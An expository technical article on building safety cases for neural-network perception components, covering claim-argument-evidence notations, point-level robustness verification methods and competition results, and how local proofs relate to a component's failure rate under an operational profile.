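# Safety assurance of machine-learning perception components: how safety cases are built and what checks at single inputs contribute

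## Safety cases and learned perception components

Safety assurance is the process of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, from first design to retirement. Engineers apply it to safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, railway signalling, infusion pumps and car brakes, which can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment if they behave incorrectly. A growing number of these systems contain a perception component, which turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". Increasingly, this component is a neural network trained on examples. Developers of such a system write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

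### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary is older than machine learning, and industries largely share it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For a vehicle, it helps to define a hazard more specifically as a system state that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car heading towards a person its sensors have missed is in a hazardous state even if the person steps aside in time.

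Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and what chance they have of avoiding the harm. Failing to detect a pedestrian therefore carries less risk at walking pace in a depot than at 50 km/h in a town. Residual risk is the risk that remains after designers have taken protective measures. It is acceptable (or "tolerable", a synonym in the ISO/IEC guide) if society, by its current values, accepts that level of risk in that context. "Safe" therefore never means free of risk. The guide recommends dropping the word where it adds no information, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet".

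What counts as acceptable also depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) in which the system is meant to work. Evidence gathered on dry motorways by day gives little support to a claim about wet city streets at night.

Verification checks whether a piece of work meets its specification. Validation checks whether a system built to that specification does what people need. Suppose a specification requires a detector to detect pedestrians at 40 metres. Verification can show that the detector does this, while validation may reveal that the vehicle needs 60 metres to stop on a wet road. Assurance includes both, along with the reasons for trusting their results.

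### Claims, arguments and evidence

Current safety cases follow a scheme that *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) traces to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is the factual material that supports it, such as a test report. The argument, which Toulmin called the "warrant", is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Without an argument, a test report proves very little, because a detector may pass a test on images that are very different from those it will process on the road.

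*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building safety cases for learned components. It adopts a common definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The case must be comprehensible because its readers include independent assessors and regulators, who have to be able to find any weak step and challenge it. Long prose reports make that difficult, so engineers have developed ways of showing the argument in diagrams.

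The two main notations for safety cases are the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the British safety consultancy Adelard developed. Security cases, which argue in the same way that a system is secure, mostly use the same notations. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviewed 51 studies of security cases, of which 27 suggested GSN and nine suggested CAE.

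An invented example shows how safety cases work. A driverless shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route on a hospital campus, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h, and brakes when its camera system reports a person ahead. The engineers have identified two hazards. The shuttle may keep moving towards a person in its path, or it may brake unnecessarily and so hard that standing passengers fall.

In GSN, the drawing starts at the top with a rectangle, called a goal, that contains the claim "The shuttle is acceptably safe to operate on the campus route". A context symbol beside it records the route, the daylight and the speed limit, and the claim holds only under those conditions. Below the goal, a parallelogram, called a strategy, contains the words "argue over each identified hazard". Below the strategy are two more goals, one for each hazard, stating that the engineers have reduced that hazard's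 risk to an acceptable level. An oval marked "A", attached to the strategy, records the assumption that the analysis has found all credible hazards. The engineers keep splitting goals until they can support each one directly with a circle, called a solution, which refers to an item of evidence such as the report of a braking trial. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), does not allow a goal to support itself, even indirectly. By placing the two lower goals under the top one, the engineers assert that the lower goals, if true, are sufficient to establish it. The strategy only describes that step, so deleting it would not change the assertion.

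The CAE version has the same claims and the same trial report, with an argument node ("consider each hazard in turn") in place of the strategy. It differs more in how it treats the steps. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, restrict the author to five kinds of step, which they call blocks:

- Concretion gives a vague claim a definite meaning. "Acceptably safe" might become "causes no more injuries per kilometre than the minibus it replaces".
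- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, here by hazard.
- Substitution moves a claim from one object to an equivalent one, say from the prototype to the production shuttle.
- Calculation or proof derives a value, such as the stopping distance from 20 km/h.
- Evidence incorporation attaches the trial report to the claim it directly supports.

Each block can carry a side claim stating why the step is legitimate. For the decomposition, the side claim is that the two hazards are the only credible ones. In the GSN drawing this was an assumption, which by definition has no support, but a side claim needs its own justification. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that authors often leave side claims out when they sketch a case.

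SCSC states outright that neither notation makes an argument true. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, also warns that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, since reviewers find it easier to examine what is in a drawing than to notice what is missing. For example, nothing in either drawing would prompt a reviewer to consider that the shuttle might also pull away while a passenger is still boarding.

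### How a trained network differs from ordinary safety software

To build conventional safety software, engineers start from a hazard, set a safety goal that counters it, refine the goal into requirements on the software, and write code to satisfy each requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the safety case as a record of these steps that lets a reader trace the implemented software back to the hazards. In an anti-lock brake controller, for example, a reviewer can point to the lines of code that release the brake pressure when a wheel locks.

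A perception network has no such lines. The camera image enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on, until the last layer produces an output, typically a box around each detected object with a label and a score. The developers choose the arrangement of the layers and collect images in which people have marked the right answers. An optimisation procedure then gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly agree with those answers. In older vision software, engineers decided which edges, shapes or textures mattered, whereas a deep network learns such features from the data. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) say that an advanced network has hundreds of millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. They conclude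 that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, two standard methods in automotive software safety, do not apply. Coverage, for example, measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, but a single image exercises practically all of a network's code and reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

A learned component's behaviour is also less stable than a program's. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that retraining, even on the same data, may produce a structurally different network. Parts of an earlier safety assessment may not apply to the new network.

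A harder problem is writing the requirement that the code must meet. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". Taken literally, this excludes somebody in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter and a man lying in the road. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" comes closer to the intent, but it gives no rule for deciding which patterns of pixels show a person. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can only partly define people's everyday categories and that examples are needed as well. *The missing link* (2021) observes that developers turn to machine learning because such tasks are difficult to specify, so training replaces programming and the safety argument lacks the specification it would normally rest on.

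Salay and Czarnecki think the training set cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, while a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative and tends to contain few of the rare, dangerous cases. Training also does not verify the network, because it fits the network to the same examples that would be used to check it.

Developers can partly specify a learned perception component. Salay and colleagues note that they can state the high-level requirement ("identify pedestrians"), trace it to a hazard, and set detailed requirements for the data. They can also write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to discard absurd detections. But the trail from requirements has a gap in the middle, because developers lack a complete rule that connects images to correct answers.

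Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, would still be usable for learned components. They counted strongly recommended methods double in their tally.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
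| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Both conditions usually apply to a perception network, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. These figures are shares of a list, based on two researchers' judgement, and do not measure how many faults the lost methods would have caught.

The gap remains. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still attributes the difficulty of analysing the safety of learned perception to the lack of specifications, and uses a substitute called a perception contract. For each true state of the system, the contract specifies a set of outputs that includes whatever the real perception module produces in at least some of the relevant environments. Engineers can then analyse the rest of the system against that set without having to define what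 counts as a pedestrian.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

A system can become hazardous because part of it malfunctions. For example, a solder joint on the camera board cracks, a bit flips in memory, or a programming error drops every tenth frame. ISO 26262 addresses such malfunctions on the premise that the intended function would be safe if performed correctly.

That premise fits sensing the environment less well. On a winter afternoon, the campus shuttle drives into low sun. The camera and processor are working and the network computes its output correctly from its weights, yet it fails to detect a standing person. This is a functional insufficiency, a limitation that can cause a hazard even when the system works as built. A separate ISO standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such insufficiencies. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies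 of specification, such as a missing requirement to detect people lying down, from insufficiencies of performance, such as a detector that handles standing people well except against the sun. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition.

Hazards from learned perception mostly arise without a malfunction. A malfunction is a departure from intended behaviour, and nobody has fully specified the intended behaviour of a perception network. Errors are also normal in a finished network. Salay and colleagues advise designers to assume that a learned component will fail periodically, and they add that its measured error rate is only a statistical estimate. ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazards in fault-free systems, and considers both particularly relevant to machine learning.

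The line between faults and functional insufficiencies is not perfectly sharp. If careless annotators left cyclists unmarked in the training images, the result could be called a fault. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies can be read this way but keeps them separate because they are remedied differently, by better sensors, a narrower operational design domain, or a search for unknown triggering conditions. Salay and colleagues also argue that a learned component fails in the same way as any other software, by giving a wrong output for some input, so existing failure analysis still applies. That seems right for tracing how a missed pedestrian affects the vehicle, but such analysis is less useful for finding out when the network will miss one. Ordinary malfunctions also remain possible, since the network runs on hardware that can break.

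### Which claims need support

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, frame the claim to establish about a trained model as a contract: if an input satisfies stated assumptions, the output meets stated guarantees with a probability above a set target. With a full specification, the claim could be the stronger M(i) = T(i) for every input i, where M is the model and T gives the correct answer. They settle for the weaker claim because nobody can write out T for pedestrians, and no practical network is right on every input.

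Even this claim depends on several others. Burton and colleagues name six points that need an argument of their own:

1. The assumptions about the operational design domain and the neighbouring components are valid.
2. The guarantees are strong enough to satisfy the safety requirements of the whole system.
3. The training process and the choice of model lead to a function that meets its requirements.
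4. The training data are sufficient.
5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The results obtained on the test data support the claimed performance.

Much research on neural networks has focused on point-level safety, the property that a network's output stays the same, or stays acceptable, throughout a stated region around one input. Some of the results are mathematical proofs, and ASEMS ranks formal proof above statistics, expert review and appeals to good process. However, that ranking concerns how firmly an argument ties evidence to its claim, and here the claim covers only one image and its close variants. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) place such local results at the lowest of three levels, below the reliability of the component and the safety of the complete system, and try to connect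 the levels. Which claims must hold before anyone may rely on a learned perception component, and which of them can a check at one input support?

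## What it means for a network to be safe at one input

A check at one input does not require the missing specification. An engineer can take one photograph of a pedestrian and assert that all nearly identical photographs also show a pedestrian. That assertion is exact enough to prove or refute for a given network.

### The definition

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define safety for a single decision. Take a network N, an input x and a region η that contains x. The network is safe for x and η if it gives every point in η the class that it gives x:

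N(y) = N(x) for all y in η.

A single point y that the network classifies differently from x refutes the claim. Such a point is an adversarial example, and it may look the same as x to a person.

The user chooses the region, usually as all inputs within some distance of x. Much of the work on images measures distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most two steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with five permitted settings for each, the region contains about 10^2147 images.

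The formula compares y with the network's own output for x. The true class enters only through Huang and colleagues' assumption that a human observer would put every point in the region in the same class as x. They also allow the region to lie in a hidden layer, where it is a set of activations (the numbers the layer passes on), but the class still comes from the last layer.

A second version of the definition adds a set of allowed manipulations, which are changes that should not affect the class, such as scratches, a different camera angle or different lighting. Huang and colleagues use the term "ladder" for a sequence of manipulations that starts at x and continues until it leaves the region. The network is safe for x with respect to the region and the manipulations if the class does not change along any ladder, provided that the ladders include every valid choice at every step and together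 cover the region.

Safety under a set of manipulations is weaker than safety throughout the region, because the class might change and change back between two steps. Huang and colleagues prove that safety throughout the region implies safety under any set of manipulations. The converse holds if the manipulations are minimal, meaning so fine that any change of class within a step shows up at one of its ends. They acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, but digital images help because no pixel value can change by less than one unit.

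They also remark that their notion of safety does not depend on the input distribution. An image that the camera will record every morning counts the same as one it will never record. Statistical risk, by contrast, weights each misclassification by how likely the input is.

### Exhaustive search and exact solving

Sampling points from the region can find an adversarial example but cannot prove that none exists, so a verifier has to cover the whole region. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it confirms a property only when the property holds. A verifier is complete if it can also determine in every case whether the property holds, given enough time.

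Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV, covers the region by search, using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. DLV starts with a region and a set of small steps in one layer, usually the input layer, and looks for a sequence of these steps along which the class changes. If it finds none, it computes a matching region and finer steps for the next layer and repeats the search there. A change of class found in a hidden layer needs a further check, because there may be no input in the original region that produces those activations.

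For the given region and manipulations, the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. The number of combinations limits which regions are practical to search. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit can increase, decrease or stay the same, one round of steps already has about 10^374 outcomes. Huang and colleagues therefore select a limited number of dimensions whose values lie furthest from the layer's average, and assume that the features of an image are independent so that they can search them separately. They also relax the matching between layers, because exact matching led to impractically small steps. The search is therefore exhaustive only over a reduced region, and its guarantee does not cover every pixel.

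A solver can analyze a network of ReLU neurons exactly, without small steps. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the solver fixes which case applies to each neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and finding its lowest score is a routine calculation called linear programming. But if n neurons can switch cases within the region, there are up to 2^n combinations of cases.

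No known method avoids this growth in general, because deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why by turning 3-SAT puzzles, a standard type of hard logic puzzle, into ReLU networks. Solving a puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Other neurons detect inputs other than 0 and 1. The network has an input that violates the stated property exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

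NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### Bounds, splitting and a two-neuron example

Most current verifiers try to avoid the enumeration by computing limits on the network's output. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand:

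- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score = h1 − h2, with class A if the score is positive.

At the input (1, 0.5), the neurons output 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1 and the class is A. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.3, the possible inputs form a square centered on (1, 0.5). Is the class A throughout that square?

Interval bound propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, enclosing each layer's activations in a box. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) notes that this takes only two passes through the network. In the example, x1 lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.8, so h1 lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and h2 between 0 and 1.1. The score therefore lies between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 2.1 − 0 = 2.1. Because this range includes both negative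 and positive values, the bounds don't show whether the score can change sign.

The bound is loose because it combines values that cannot occur together. The lowest h1 occurs only at x1 = 0.7, and the highest h2 occurs only at x1 = 1.3.

Splitting into cases gives the exact minimum score instead of a loose bound. In this square h1 is always positive, so only h2 can switch between zero and positive. If x1 is at least x2, the score is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is never below 0.4. If x1 is less than x2, then h2 is 0 and the score is x1 + x2, which is above 1.4. The minimum is therefore 0.4, and the network is safe at this point. The property first fails at radius 0.5, where x2 and the score can both reach 0.

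Linear bound propagation comes between the two methods. It bounds each neuron by straight-line functions of the inputs, and so keeps track of the fact that h1 and h2 share x1. Over this square, h2 never exceeds (11/12)(x1 − x2 + 0.1), the line that joins the ends of its curve. Subtracting that from x1 + x2 gives a score of at least 0.35, enough for a proof without any splitting. At larger radii the linear bound fails as well:

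| Radius | Lowest score by interval bounds | Lowest score by linear bounds | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 | 0 |

At radius 0.45 a verifier has to split. Branch and bound first computes a bound and stops if it is conclusive. Otherwise, it splits on one neuron or one input and bounds each part separately. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds and includes the result of each split in them.

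Interval and linear bounds on their own are sound but incomplete, so a positive lower bound proves robustness but a negative one is inconclusive. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that loose bounds can therefore make a robust input look non-robust. Branch and bound can in principle settle every case for a ReLU network, but in practice it often runs out of time.

Randomised smoothing gives another kind of certificate. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network outputs class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then outputs A for every input within Euclidean distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse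 of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that distance is about 0.58.

This works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. But the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Engineers also have to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. A Euclidean distance of 0.58 is also a very small change per value when spread evenly over an image. If the image has 150,528 values ranging from 0 to 1, each moves by 0.0015, less than half of one grey step.

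### Hard cases for the definition

A network that outputs "dog" for every image is safe at every point and for every region, because its output never changes. The formula does not include the correct class, so it does not exclude this network.

A network can also be robust at an input it misclassifies. Suppose the shuttle's network classifies a photograph of a crouching child as background by a wide margin. A verifier may then prove that the network classifies every image in the region around the photograph as background too. The proof is valid, and it shows that small changes to the image will not correct the error. Engineers can make the check fail in such cases by requiring N(y) to equal the true label of x instead of N(x). The "dog" network then passes only on images of dogs.

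The stricter formula still depends on the region, which can be too small to matter. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark for a robot's camera that moves slightly indoors, the regions cover shifts of around 0.01 millimetres or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. The shuttle on the hospital campus, at 20 km/h and 30 frames per second, moves about 19 centimetres between frames, so a proof for one frame under a region as small as MetaRoom's would not cover the next.

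A region can also be so large that the true class changes inside it. In the two-neuron example, suppose that the right answer is A only when x2 is above 0.3. The square of radius 0.3 extends down to x2 = 0.2, and the network outputs A throughout the square. Proving the network safe there also proves that it is wrong where x2 is between 0.2 and 0.3. For images, a radius of half the full brightness range is too large, because the region around every image then contains the same uniform grey image. A network that was safe at that radius for both a stop sign and an empty road would have to put them in the same class.

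Huang and colleagues handle this by assuming that the user has chosen a region in which people would assign every input the same class. The user therefore supplies part of the missing specification by choosing the region. A box around the pixel values is convenient for computation but describes outdoor conditions poorly. It includes faint noise that cameras may never produce, and at the usual radii it excludes the effects of low sun, which changes many pixels by far more than a few grey levels.

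The region can also be a set of images generated by a second network. One competition benchmark uses such a network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on every version within a set range. Six tools settled all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. How relevant those proofs are depends on whether the generating network produces the distortions that occur in practice.

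### Accuracy, global robustness and reliability

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly, regardless of how it classifies the inputs around them. Certified accuracy also requires point-level safety, so it counts only the correctly classified inputs for which a verifier has proved that the class stays the same throughout the region around the input.

Accuracy and certified accuracy can be far apart even for networks trained for robustness. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks on small photographs, with 10,000 test images each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% at radius 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for radius 8/255, had 57.2% and 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures at radius 1/255 were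 41.2% and 27.8%. The larger radius on CIFAR-10 came with much lower accuracy, so a developer who requires a wide region may get a network that misses more objects.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, against 6.6% for the narrower network. If the images left undecided turned out to be safe, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy.

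A network can have high test accuracy and still not be robust at individual inputs. The competition includes three traffic-sign classifiers with binarised weights (each weight is +1 or −1), the best of which is 96.5% accurate on German signs. The verifiers examined three images per network at radii from 1 to 15 and proved none of the 45 instances safe. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36 of them and left the other nine undecided. Nine images are too few to estimate how robust these networks are in general.

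Global robustness means that a network is safe at every input. No network that outputs more than one class can meet this definition literally if the radius is fixed and the input space is unbroken, because any series of small enough steps from an image of one class to an image of another must include two neighbouring images that the network classifies differently. Workable definitions therefore exempt inputs near a class boundary or limit how quickly the scores can change.

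Verifiers check some properties over an entire input space. In the competition's Cersyve benchmark, the networks represent safety certificates for control systems, and the property has to hold in every state. Those systems have two to six state variables, and engineers can write a rule for which states are safe. A camera image has thousands of variables, and engineers have no such rule for images. According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), existing methods can verify only local robustness for learned object detectors and pose estimators, which work out an object's position and orientation.

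A network's reliability in use depends on its misclassification probability, which is the chance that the network will assign the wrong class to the next input from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs met in service). A proof at one input does not show how often such inputs occur.

### What verifiers can handle now

The best public record of how verification tools perform is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on comparable rented hardware. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition had 13 tools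 and 30 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof.

Its results on the image benchmarks were more mixed:

| Benchmark (instances) | Network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 3.6 million parameters | 139 | 38 | 23 |
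| Vision transformer (200) | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 (18) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (100) | 0.5–7.4 million parameters | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs (45) | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Simplified YOLO detector (72) | 52 × 52-pixel input | 66 | 0 | 6 |

These shares describe the tools' performance and do not estimate how many ordinary images are safe. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the proposers removed instances that a simple method could prove. For the transformers, they also removed instances where a standard attack found an adversarial example.

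The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, in regions ranging from a change to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller and were checked within a radius of only 1/255, but 77 of their instances were still undecided after 100 seconds. Transformers contain operations that straight lines approximate badly. Difficulty also depends on the size of the region and how the network was trained.

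Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances in little more than a second each. That would be a striking advance, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose a verifier that wrongly reports "safe", because most of the refutable instances are gone.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with none in the main track. A safety case that cites a verifier's proof therefore also needs grounds for trusting the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that a separate program could check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

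Rounding weakens the guarantee further. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in finite precision, so results very close to a class boundary can differ between the two. In 2026 the organisers began to require that a counterexample lie exactly inside the stated region. A counterexample whose output meets the condition only to within 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

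Object detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they output a list of boxes with scores and labels. The first step is to define when two outputs count as the same. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, the value is 1/14. The detector is stable at an image if this value stays above a threshold, 0.5 in the paper's experiments, throughout the region.

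The check has two steps. An existing verifier first computes a range for each coordinate of the predicted box. The second step finds the box within those ranges that overlaps least with the true box. Because the overlap only decreases as a coordinate moves away from its true value, the lowest overlap is at an extreme of the ranges, or is zero if the box can collapse.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to 40 synthetic images, each 256 by 256 pixels, of a runway seen from an approaching aircraft. The network had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The largest noise radius was 0.002, about half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They assumed that the disturbance doesn't change the runway's true position, which excludes camera movement.

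The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a version of the YOLOv2 object detector with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. An instance counts as proved if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. The property covers only the network's raw output, not the later step that chooses among overlapping boxes. *ROSAR (2024)*, a paper on object detection in sonar images, uses a stricter property, which is violated if a predicted box's score falls below a threshold or its class changes. The paper describes verifying real-sized detectors as infeasible in most cases.

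Formal verification has since become feasible for small detectors, but according to *LipSSD* (2026) it is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. A form of randomised smoothing that uses the median output can provide guarantees for both the boxes and their classes, within a Euclidean radius. It is slow because the detector has to process many noisy copies of every frame, and *LipSSD* describes such methods as difficult to deploy where detections must arrive quickly.

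## From checked inputs to the failure rate of a component

Suppose the engineers of the campus shuttle collect 10,000 camera images from the route, and a verifier proves the network safe in a small region around every one. They might conclude that the network is reliable. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The network gives the same class to every input in each region.
2. That class is correct.
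3. The images that the camera records in service lie in the checked regions, or are similar enough for the network to treat them in the same way.
4. The checked images occur in the same proportions as the images in service.

The verifier has proved only the first.

### Where the inference breaks

The second premise requires the stricter check against the true label, which a person has to supply for each image. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier "astute" at an input if it passes that check.

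The third premise is the weakest. The important question is whether new real images fall into the regions around old ones. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that verified regions around reference inputs were too tight to cover the inputs in a test set. The regions are also tiny compared with the space of possible images. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a region of radius 2/255 contains about one in 10^5251 of them. For a camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, gave the number of possible inputs as 256^1,800,000. These figures overstate the problem, because nearly all possible images are visual static that no camera will record.

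Everyday changes other than low sun also take an image out of its region. If the shuttle's movement shifts the picture by one pixel, a point on the edge of a dark coat against a white wall can change by 150 grey levels, although the region allows a change of only two. Rain or a person turning sideways alters far more of the picture.

The fourth premise fails whenever the mix of inputs in the test set differs from the mix in service. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% correct answers, while a user with the reverse proportions would get about 59%.

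### The operational profile and the misclassification probability

To repair the inference, engineers have to weight each region by its probability under the operational profile, the distribution of inputs met in service. Dong and colleagues write the misclassification probability λ as an integral over that distribution:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Op(x) is the probability density of input x under the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. λ is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies over a long period of use.

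Nobody can evaluate that integral directly for a camera. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the input space into m small cells that do not overlap, and rewrite the integral as a sum:

λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i, for i from 1 to m.

Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the network's error rate within that cell. The sum exactly equals the integral, so any error in the result comes from engineers' estimates of Op_i and λ_i.

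Three large "cells" with invented numbers show how the weighting works for the shuttle:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00068 |

Low sun makes up 1% of the inputs and about 74% of the misclassifications. Eliminating every error on clear days would reduce λ by 13%, while halving the error rate in low sun would reduce it by 37%. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be 0.017, which is 25 times too high.

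At 30 frames per second, a λ of 0.00068 means one misclassified frame every 49 seconds on average. The danger depends partly on how the errors cluster. Dong and colleagues treat successive inputs as independent, but consecutive video frames are almost identical. The chance of missing a person in ten given frames in a row would be around 10^-32 if errors were independent, but could be close to 0.0005 if the misses are caused by glare that lasts for several seconds.

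### How far proofs can lower the bound

A proof that the network gives the correct class throughout a cell sets that cell's λ_i to zero. Without other evidence, the only safe value for an unproved cell is 1. Suppose the engineers achieve something far beyond current tools and prove the shuttle's network correct for all clear and rainy conditions, which is 99% of the operational probability. Then

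λ ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

This bound is about 15 times the actual λ in the example. A bound of one in a million would need proofs covering 99.9999% of the operational probability, and the last inputs covered would be the rare ones the engineers know least about.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) presented the first version of the model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They suggest ranking the cells by probability and evaluating them from the top until their probabilities add up to, say, 99%. They would give the remaining cells either the worst-case value of 1 or an average based on the cells already evaluated. Using the average is hazardous when errors concentrate in rare conditions. The average error rate over clear and rainy inputs is 0.00018, and applying it to low sun as well gives a λ of 0.00018, just over a quarter of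 the correct value.

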